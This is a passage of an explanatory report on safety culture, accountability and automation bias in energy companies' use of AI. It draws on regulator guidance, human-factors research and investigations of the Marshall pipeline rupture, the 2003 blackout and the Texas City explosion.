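# Safety culture and accountability for AI decisions in energy companies

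## Which decisions do energy companies give to AI, and what do safety culture and accountability mean there?

Energy companies produce, move and supply electricity, oil and gas, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. Grid companies use it to forecast demand and wind farm output. Oil companies use it to spot failing pumps, interpret seismic surveys and plan wells, and some nuclear plants use it to sort defect reports. AI here means computer systems that do tasks which usually require human intelligence. Much of it is machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from past data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. These systems produce automated outputs, which are forecasts, alarms, classifications, recommendations or control actions that come from a computer, whether or not it uses AI.

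Automated outputs are sometimes wrong, and on a gas platform or in a grid control room, acting on a wrong one without checking it can contribute to a fire or a blackout. Safety culture largely determines whether staff check the output, and accountability concerns who must answer for what happens. Both depend on how much of the decision the company has handed over to AI.

### How far the system acts

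The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and Canada. In a November 2024 white paper, it sorted AI in grid operations into three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. In decision support, the system informs a person, who decides. A co-pilot proposes specific actions, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Under active control, the system acts by itself, and a person at most monitors it and intervenes.

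ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a good example of decision support, a tool that forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, and it needs these forecasts because empty batteries can't supply power when demand peaks in the evening. The tool averages the forecasts of seven machine-learning models, and an eighth model is available for some kinds of extreme weather. The forecasts cover two hours to a week ahead and are updated every hour. The tool does not control the batteries. ERCOT's staff read the forecasts and decide what, if anything, to do.

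The Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor (2026) plans wells and fields in a way that comes close to the co-pilot mode. Its software generates thousands of alternative plans, and its experts concentrate on the best of them. Equinor says that in the third phase of Johan Sverdrup, a large North Sea field, the software came up with a solution nobody had considered, which saved the field's partners 12 million dollars. The fit with NERC's scheme is loose because planning a well takes far longer than a control room decision, but in both cases the software proposes options and people choose among them.

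Battery storage is the clearest example of active control. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, lists it in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026). Software controls the batteries according to forecasts of generation and demand, and no one has to approve each charge and discharge. Ofgem warns that if the software malfunctions, it could damage the battery and anything connected to it, or shut equipment down at the wrong time and cause further failures.

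The modes describe how a company uses a model, so the same model can move from one mode to another. A demand forecast is decision support when a person reads it. If the forecast goes straight to a battery controller, it becomes part of active control, and the same errors reach the controller without a person checking them first. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, make such moves easier. Ofgem expanded its guidance on transparency partly because energy companies are using more of these agents.

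Human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it, therefore differs by mode. With decision support, the person can ignore the output and consult other sources. With a co-pilot, the person can reject every option shown but may never learn of one that the software left out. With active control, the person has to notice a problem while it is already happening.

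### How much of this is in use

In 2022 the picture was still one of interest and early projects. CIGRÉ, an international association of power system engineers, set up a working group that year on AI in grid control. CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators (the companies or bodies that keep a grid in balance), which the group ran between late 2022 and early 2023. It asked where they were using AI or considering it. The group then picked five uses for closer study, going by their maturity and the sector's interest:

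- forecasting renewable generation
- checking whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden fault
- managing alarms
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving overloaded lines

All five can fit into an operator's ordinary working routine.

In its guidance of 13 May 2026, Ofgem wrote that AI in the British energy sector had gone "from early pilot deployment to increasing operational use" since the first edition a year before. This is a judgement rather than a count, but Ofgem is well placed to make it because it runs regular sessions with companies that want to try AI.

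Equinor has more than 150 AI tools in its register, according to Jan Tore Ludvigsen, its head of organisational safety and human factors. He gave the figure in *AI on human terms*, a 2025 interview in the journal of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the country's offshore safety regulator. The company estimates that AI was worth 130 million dollars to it and its partners in 2025, and more than 330 million since 2020. Over a third of the total since 2020 comes from predictive maintenance, in which models use data from 24,000 sensors on more than 700 rotating machines to try to predict failures. Equinor did not explain in its announcement how it calculated these sums, and it has good reason to count generously. The size of the register also reveals little about risk, because a tool that helps someone find a requirement in a manual counts the same as one that monitors a compressor. The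 figures do show that AI has become ordinary equipment at a large operator, and that management has a financial reason to want more of it.

Equinor says it mainly applies "traditional" machine learning to its operational data, so most of the AI systems behind those savings are not chatbots. Its employees also have copilots, chatbots and agents for other tasks.

### How a learned model differs from a fixed rule

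Energy companies used automation long before machine learning, but a learned model is much harder to test than a fixed rule. A conventional program might raise an alarm whenever the temperature of a bearing in a gas compressor passes 90 °C. An engineer can read that rule, test it at 89 and 91 °C, and ask whoever chose 90 why they chose it. A learned model may not contain such a rule. Its developers give it records of compressors that failed and compressors that kept running, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those records. The model may catch a failure that no single threshold would, because it combines temperature, vibration and pressure.

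Ofgem states that AI systems cannot be fully tested or completely explained, and that it may be impossible to work out how uncertain an AI component is. Some rough arithmetic shows why full testing is out of reach. Equinor has about 34 sensors for each machine it monitors. If every sensor could give just ten different readings, one machine could produce 10³⁴ combinations. A fixed rule would face the same number of combinations, but its tester knows where the output changes and can test on both sides of that point. Nobody knows in advance where a complex learned model's output changes, so the tester can only sample. Ofgem draws the contrast with other software a little sharply, since large conventional programs also go into service with faults that no test found. But their engineers have established methods for looking for faults, and can usually trace a fault to a line of code once it appears.

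A model learns from data for a particular period, and its outputs become less accurate when conditions later change in ways nobody foresaw. This is called model drift. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the Texas grid is changing, at times very fast. A fixed rule can also become outdated, but anyone can read it and see that its 90 °C limit no longer suits the new bearing. Ofgem's list of changes also includes shifts in the organisation's trust in the AI component. A control room that double-checked a new forecast in its first winter may have stopped by its third, even though the model may have become less accurate in the meantime.

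How a learned model reaches its output may also be hidden. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Several techniques can partly explain a model's output. One of them, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs, using a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. An engineer might learn from it that vibration accounted for most of an alarm. SHAP shows which inputs influenced the output, but not whether the output is right. ERCOT attributes the slow uptake of machine learning in its own operations partly to the difficulty of explaining results. Ofgem points out that without extra checks, a malfunction in a black box can be indistinguishable from normal working.

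Fixed rules also carry risk, because a company that refuses learned models altogether keeps the errors of its old methods, which can be large. In August 2025, ERCOT was still using a rule-based program to check its market for abnormal prices, most of which come from bad input data. The program was slow and error-prone, and it could miss some problems for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical tests with learned models. It reports that the new tool is faster and better at finding the cause, though these are early results from the tool's own developer.

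If no one can fully test the model, much of the safety has to come from what surrounds it. Ofgem expects the broader system, not just the AI component, to contribute much of the overall reliability. That system consists of engineering, such as an independent device that can trip the compressor regardless of the model's output, and of people and their habits.

### Safety culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, defined nuclear safety culture in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) as the core values and behaviours that result from a shared commitment by leaders and individuals to "emphasize safety over competing goals". Outside nuclear power, safety culture means much the same thing. It is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it competes with other goals.

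The competition is the important part of the definition, because every energy company favours safety when it requires no sacrifice. Suppose a monitoring model rates a compressor as healthy, but a technician walking past hears a worrying noise. Stopping the machine would cut production for a day and would look foolish if the model is right. In a strong safety culture, it is normal for her to ask for the stop and for her manager to take the request seriously. In a company with a weak safety culture, which may have identical written procedures, she sees the healthy rating and walks on.

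Companies often buy or build AI tools to save money, a goal that competes with safety. Ludvigsen thinks that AI currently improves efficiency more than safety. He also said that Equinor dropped an AI assistant for the control room after operators tried it in a simulator and its decisions proved insufficiently reliable. This is one example from the company's own safety manager, and it doesn't show how many weaker tools went into use, but it is the sort of decision that makes a safety culture visible. Ludvigsen would keep machine learning out of control systems until companies can document that it is reliable and that people can retain control. His position is more cautious than that of a grid company that lets software run its batteries.

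### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes accountability, responsibility and liability. People use these words interchangeably, and some languages draw the distinctions differently. The OECD defines accountability as the expectation that a person or organisation can give reasons for its decisions and will act to do better after a bad outcome. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between someone and what happened, and it can also carry a moral expectation. Liability means adverse legal consequences. Narrower definitions are useful for an energy company. Accountability is then the duty to explain and answer for a decision or system to a named person or body, responsibility belongs to whoever should have prevented the harm, and liability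 is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

Six parties are often involved when something goes wrong. The control room operator watches the grid or plant in real time and has minutes, sometimes seconds, to act. (The industry also calls whole companies "operators".) Engineers look after the equipment and the models, and have longer to think. The system owner is the manager who answers for a particular AI tool. The board is above them and, in Ofgem's view, should be accountable and have ultimate oversight. A vendor may have developed the tool. The regulator sets requirements and asks questions after an incident.

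In a hypothetical case, a regional electricity company buys a demand forecasting model from a vendor. Over the next two winters, thousands of households install heat pumps. The model was trained on earlier winters, so it starts to underestimate demand on cold evenings. An engineer is supposed to compare the forecasts with actual demand every month but doesn't do so for three months. One freezing evening, demand is far above the forecast the control room operator used for planning, and the operator has to cut power to an industrial estate for two hours.

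The system owner is accountable and, even if they did nothing wrong, must explain to the board and the regulator why the company relied on this model, what checks it had and what the company will change. The engineer is responsible, at least in part, because the monthly comparison would have exposed the drift. The company is liable if the law or a contract entitles the estate to compensation. The system owner can explain little without records of which version of the model was running and who approved it, which is why the OECD asks for traceability of the data, processes and decisions behind an AI system.

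If the engineer had reported the drift in November and a director had refused to fund retraining, most of the responsibility would move to the director, but the system owner would still have to explain what happened and the company would still have to pay. If the vendor had known about the weakness and not disclosed it, the vendor would share the responsibility and perhaps the liability.

The control room operator's responsibility is the hardest to judge. She could see the weather, and a colleague might say that she should have doubted the forecast. Whether she could reasonably have doubted it depends on how often it had been right before, whether she had anything to compare it with, and how her managers had treated the last person who overrode it. Ludvigsen objects to technology companies that call a product fit for safety-critical use provided that a human monitors it, because this passes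 the responsibility to the end user. In the imagined case, that would be the operator, who didn't choose the model and whose job didn't include checking it.

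## Why do competent engineers accept wrong automated outputs?

The control room operator in the imagined case may have been good at her job. If the demand forecast had been right on every cold evening she could remember, relying on it was a sensible habit until the heat pumps arrived.

Competent engineers may accept wrong automated outputs because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An engineer makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, for example by leaving a failing pump running because no alarm has sounded. She makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong output despite contradictory evidence, for example by shutting down a healthy pump because of a false alarm while every gauge reads normal.

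### How checking declines

Suppose a tool gives one recommendation a day and 2 per cent are wrong. An engineer who starts using it has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing thirty correct outputs in a row. Each correct output gives her a little more reason to trust the tool, but each check takes as long as it did on the first day. At ten minutes a check, she would spend more than eight hours on average for every error she found, and her manager may well question whether that time was well spent.

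An engineer may gradually check a tool's outputs less often or less thoroughly. NERC describes operators who begin by verifying what a tool recommends and end up just pressing the button. This can happen without anyone deciding to stop checking.

Engineers who stop checking a tool's outputs notice only the errors that cause visible problems. They therefore see fewer errors than before and may conclude that the tool has improved.

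The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer mistakes.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of earlier research, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. When things go wrong in a control room, operators have many tasks to handle at once, so their experience may protect them less than their employers hope.

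### What operators lose when a machine does the work

Reduced checking would matter less if people could take over effectively whenever the automation failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they often can't. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where operators had gone from controlling the equipment by hand to watching a computer do it. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which often include taking over in an emergency.

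Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An operator who has spent years monitoring a plant she once controlled by hand may have lost this skill, and she has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned by running a plant manually, which their successors would never have done. Similarly, an engineer who joins a grid company after it adopts a forecasting model may never learn to produce a forecast herself.

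An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no time to do this and must act on very little information. The automation may even have hidden the problem, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault, such as a leak, can hold the readings steady until it reaches the limit of what it can correct.

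Engineers can't rely on close watching to catch wrong outputs. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

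Bainbridge's most awkward point for AI is that a company installs a computer because it makes some decision better than a person can, and then asks a person to confirm that the decision is right. She called this an impossible task, since the person can at best judge whether the decision looks acceptable. She proposed that where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. A complex learned model usually fails that requirement, and an explanation technique such as SHAP meets it only in part.

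*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and examples from plants, so it gives no rate for the problems it describes. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the question using published case studies and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Those cases had been selected for publication, so the paper could not establish how common the ironies were.

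Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of the argument. A person is "out of the loop" when the automation does the work and she only watches. Their participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the program failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The amount of control people kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working something out to passively receiving it. That is a reason to expect larger losses under active control than with decision support, though a laboratory navigation task is very different from running a gas plant.

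### Experiments with an imperfect aid

To measure how often people accept wrong outputs, researchers need a task in which they know every right answer. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential experiment of this kind in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate.

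The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for those without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Knowing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds. But they answered those questions after the flights, and those who had relied heavily on the aid might describe it that way in hindsight.

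The aid nevertheless improved the overall result. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. Subtracting Skitka's figures shows that students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. The experiment counted every event equally, which an energy company can't do. If the 88 are routine adjustments and one of the twelve is a gas leak, the aid could do much more harm than good despite the higher total.

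Studies of professionals are better evidence here than studies of students, who have little to lose when they use a simulator for course credit. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits airline-type flying tasks that allowed both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

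Some pilots also "remembered" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. So a person who acted on a false alarm might sincerely report afterwards that the gauges had confirmed it. This also suggests that telling people to look at the other instruments is only part of the answer, because an engineer who doesn't skip the contradicting gauge may still explain it away or fail to take it in.

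Many people in the grid industry are more confident than these results justify. In a NERC survey of 47 industry respondents, 53 per cent agreed that they would know when the tool was giving them a bad answer. The survey was small and measured confidence rather than the ability to spot errors. Some of the 25 who agreed may be right, particularly about outputs that are wildly wrong. The 22 who did not agree matter just as much, because human oversight of AI relies on the person noticing bad answers.

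### Does the effect hold with AI advice?

Skitka's participants were students using a simple program from the 1990s. Recent research on AI has found mixed results overall, but more encouraging ones for experts.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at studies of AI systems that explain their outputs. Nine found evidence of automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform for tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers try to finish many tasks quickly, so they have a reason not to check the AI's outputs. Two more studies used experts, but on tasks outside their work. The last three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies, so one of the survey's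 counts must be wrong.) All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

This is good evidence against assuming that engineers behave like paid crowdworkers, but weaker evidence that they are safe from automation bias. There are only about seven studies, and experts in an experiment know that someone is examining their decisions. They also probably haven't had two years of correct outputs from the same tool. According to the survey, most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, which are harder to judge. Demand forecasts and warnings of equipment failure are also predictions.

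*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the United States Military Academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Switching from their own answer to the AI's wrong one counted as automation bias, and the rates were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the two groups. These are far below the 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment, but the tasks were very different. The rates may also be lower because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, so its low rates are not evidence that people notice problems an AI system fails to mention.

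It is also unclear who is most at risk. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found earlier research inconclusive on whether inexperience, overconfidence and mental workload consistently contribute to automation bias. The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on the task. Some evidence supports the common assumption that juniors are more easily swayed. Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with them. But deferring to a good system may be the right choice for a junior doctor, so this doesn't by itself show bias.

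The effect seems to occur with AI too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches the same view and adds that the effect's size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The 65 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for a control room. An operator knows the work and has a stake in it, like the survey's experts, and has several things to watch at once, like Skitka's students. Unlike either group, she may use the same tool every day for years.

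### Undue distrust

Engineers can also trust a tool too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She described monitoring as a boring job with great responsibility, which gave people no chance to acquire or keep the skills that the responsibility required. Switching to manual gave the operators some practice, but they did it without their managers' agreement and lost whatever the automation did better than they could.

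Distrust can worsen performance even when the person never overrides anything. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload.

An engineer who overrides too often can make more mistakes than the tool she is checking. With the tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a very suspicious engineer might catch every error but also reject one in twenty correct outputs. She would then wrongly reject 4.9 per cent of all outputs, more than twice the tool's own error rate. Some of these mistakes do little harm, such as an unnecessary inspection of a pump. But if she replaces a good demand forecast with a poor one of her own, the company may have too little generation ready that evening.

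Telling engineers to be more sceptical can therefore make decisions worse. The aim is for engineers to rely on a tool as much as its record in the current conditions justifies. An engineer who accepts a forecast on an ordinary day in May but questions it in the first severe cold spell after a change in demand is using it well.

### How much a human check is worth

Companies often justify using a fallible tool by saying that a person reviews its outputs. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches.

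| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

With an alert reviewer, two wrong outputs in every thousand get through. If her vigilance falls and she catches only 50 per cent of errors, ten get through, although the tool and the written procedure are the same. The last row shows that even if the vendor then halves the tool's error rate, more errors could get through than when she was alert. To keep the number at two with the better tool, she would have to catch at least 80 per cent of errors, which will be harder because they turn up half as often.

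Two reviewers' miss rates can be multiplied only if their checks are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is just as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as any other error. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, two independent reviewers would together miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of the errors. Only 0.02 per cent of all outputs would then be wrong and unnoticed.

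A second reviewer is usually less likely to catch the errors the first one missed, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Every reviewer catches the 160 obvious errors, but each catches only half of the 40 subtle ones. One reviewer alone therefore misses 20 errors, or 10 per cent. The second reviewer catches half of those 20, so ten get through, whereas multiplying the two 10 per cent miss rates would predict only two.

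Besides finding the same errors difficult, reviewers may look at the same display, fed by the same faulty sensor, and each may relax because the other is there. Skitka tested pairs in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but one also had to solve arithmetic problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who worked alone. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected the effect of a second reviewer who caught 90 per cent of what the first one missed.

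A second check is more useful when it draws on different evidence. If a technician listens to the compressor before seeing the model's rating, the rating can't influence her judgment, though she may still miss a fault.

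## What have energy accidents and audits shown about trust in automated information?

The students in Skitka's experiments worked alone or in pairs for a few minutes at a time. Control room staff hand over between shifts, answer to managers with schedules to keep and work with instruments awaiting repair. Official investigations describe how staff handled automated information under those conditions in three accidents, none of which involved AI: an oil pipeline rupture in Michigan in 2010, the North American blackout of 2003 and a refinery explosion in Texas in 2005.

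### Marshall, 2010: a correct alarm explained away

At 5.58 p.m. on Sunday 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline called Line 6B burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, where staff were in the last minute of a planned shutdown. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the staff did over the next three shifts.

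Three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost at once. Within about five minutes, he received a severe leak alarm from the material balance system, software that raises an alarm when the volumes of oil in the pipeline don't add up. He had 29 years of experience and was requalifying after a long absence, with an equally experienced mentor. The shift lead passed the leak alarm to the analyst who looked after the software. By 6.05 the analyst had attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in a partly filled line. A bubble can look like a leak because some of the oil pumped in fills the gap instead of coming out at the other end.

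The alarm then cleared by itself. These alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing, so this was not evidence against a leak. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night, but the operator and his mentor each told investigators that they stopped worrying about it once the alarm cleared.

Nobody told the next operator about the alarms, but he knew that the Niles pump station, further up the line, was out of service for an inspection, so he expected low pressure and a difficult restart. Enbridge required a spoken handover between shifts but no written record of it.

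The operator started the line at 4.04 a.m. and had a leak alarm by 4.12. A second analyst also blamed column separation. The analyst then realised that the software was not set up for the closed valves at Niles, which gave him good reason to doubt it. Enbridge's procedures required a shutdown if operators couldn't clear column separation within ten minutes. After ten minutes, the operator reported that there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall, and the analyst and a shift lead told him to keep pumping. Another operator pointed to a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line, and a shift lead estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes.

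After almost an hour, the operator was pumping oil into the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the other end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. He had already told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking. The shift lead had him stop pumping.

At 6.35 a.m. the staff consulted the on-call supervisor. The analyst said the leak alarm was false, because the software was unreliable when column separation was present. This argument was circular, because the staff discounted the alarm based on their belief in column separation, when the alarm was some of the best evidence that they were wrong. The supervisor told them to try again. The terminal operator had said he suspected a leak, but he was busy with other problems and did not pursue it after the analyst dismissed his concern. The second attempt lasted half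 an hour. Afterwards the control room operator told the terminal, "Something about this feels wrong."

An operator on the third shift checked the pressure records, found the sharp drop at the time of the rupture and reported it. A shift lead then asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought the computer or the instruments were a more likely explanation, and pointed out that nobody had phoned to report a spill. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about a strong smell since 9.25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. The manager was willing to let the control room start the line a third time. Before it did, a gas utility worker called at 11.17 to say oil was running into a creek. Enbridge closed the valves a minute later, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

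About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil escaped, 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than 767 million dollars by the time the NTSB reported.

The leak detection software had been right from the first few minutes. The staff's mistake was therefore close to distrusting it too much, although they did trust the analysts' interpretation of it. Column separation does happen, and the second analyst knew of a real fault in the set-up. But column separation usually occurs where a line changes height or isn't full, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. No one seems to have asked whether a burst line would look any different on the screen.

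Enbridge had made this mistake before. The Canadian news site The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB as explaining that Enbridge adopted the ten-minute limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping oil into the broken line for more than an hour. According to The Tyee, the regional manager who agreed to the third restart in 2010 knew this history. The limit was a sensible safeguard because it did not depend on anyone recognising a leak, but it stopped working when a shift lead and an analyst could waive it based on the explanation it was meant to guard against.

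Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reports that the NTSB cited inadequate training of control centre staff and called the rupture an "organizational accident", rather than blaming a few careless people.

### The 2003 blackout: silence taken as good news

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. Its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

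Nobody can watch every reading from a power grid, so operators rely on alarms to direct their attention. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The software then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. An alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, but this one had none. The rest of the control system was still collecting accurate data. Operators could have found it by checking the screens one by one, but none did because they didn't know they needed to.

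The company's IT staff knew more than the operators. The server running the alarm software failed at 14.41. The stalled program moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the IT staff, who restarted the first server by 15.08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Alarms were still not coming in, but the IT staff didn't ask the operators about them. While both servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

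The operators also had telephone warnings from American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company. AEP called at 14.32 to say that a high-voltage line between the two companies had switched itself off and back on five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no record of this. At 15.19 AEP called again, now with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat some of its own evidence as a "fluke".

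Another of FirstEnergy's lines had already failed at 15.05, when it touched an overgrown tree while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. A third line touched a tree and failed at 15.32, and the line that AEP had called about failed and stayed out of service at 15.41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Power plants began to call about voltage spikes, and the operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes. One FirstEnergy operator thought that it might be "somebody else's problem". At 15.42 another told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the fault.

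Even so, when a regional grid organisation called at 15.56 about an overload on another FirstEnergy line, the staff could not confirm it and thought AEP must have had a major failure. That line went out just before 16.06, and the failures spread across eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15.41 would have kept the line in service. FirstEnergy had procedures for disconnecting customers but did not use them, because for most of the afternoon its staff did not know they had an emergency.

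The operators checked each call against their own alarm display, found nothing there and concluded that the caller was mistaken or that the trouble was elsewhere. This would have been reasonable if the display had been working. The calls were valuable because they came from people with different equipment, but the operators gave more weight to the display. AEP's decision suggests that confidence in a broken tool can spread to people who don't use it.

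A second organisation, the Midwest ISO (MISO), coordinated grid reliability in the region and should have been an independent check. But its own software for estimating the state of the grid gave no usable results from 15.05 until 15.41, and its staff learned only that evening that the line had failed at 15.05.

According to the task force, FirstEnergy took so long to piece the clues together mainly because its operators rarely shared them. They sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, and the company had no systematic briefing for incoming shifts. It seldom trained operators for emergencies and had no simulator. The alarm software had also failed before, so the company had reason to plan for working without it.

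The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the software fault was buried in some four million lines of code, but that the task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's communications, training and tree trimming. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says the alarm software's failure was not a cause at all, and attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do. The lack of an alarm to warn that the alarm system had failed fits that view, since a company can choose to have one.

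### Texas City, 2005: a reading that fell as the tower filled

BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the explosion to the restart of a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators pumped flammable liquid into the 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out.

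The tower's level instrument measured only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom, and the night shift had already filled the tower past that range. One high-level alarm sounded at 3.09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A separate alarm should also have sounded, but it was broken and nobody noticed.

The day-shift operator started with a level reading of 97 per cent, which he considered normal. The written procedure called for 50 per cent, but operators usually kept the level higher because it tended to drop during a startup and too little liquid could shut down the furnace. After a confused conversation about which storage tanks were full, he also closed the valve that let liquid out of the tower, and the reading fell as the tower filled.

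| Time | Reading | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12.42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Once liquid completely covers an instrument of this type, the reading depends on the liquid's density instead of its height. The liquid was becoming less dense as it warmed, which probably explains why the reading slowly fell. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked right to him. He believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range, but a flooded instrument can also read within that range.

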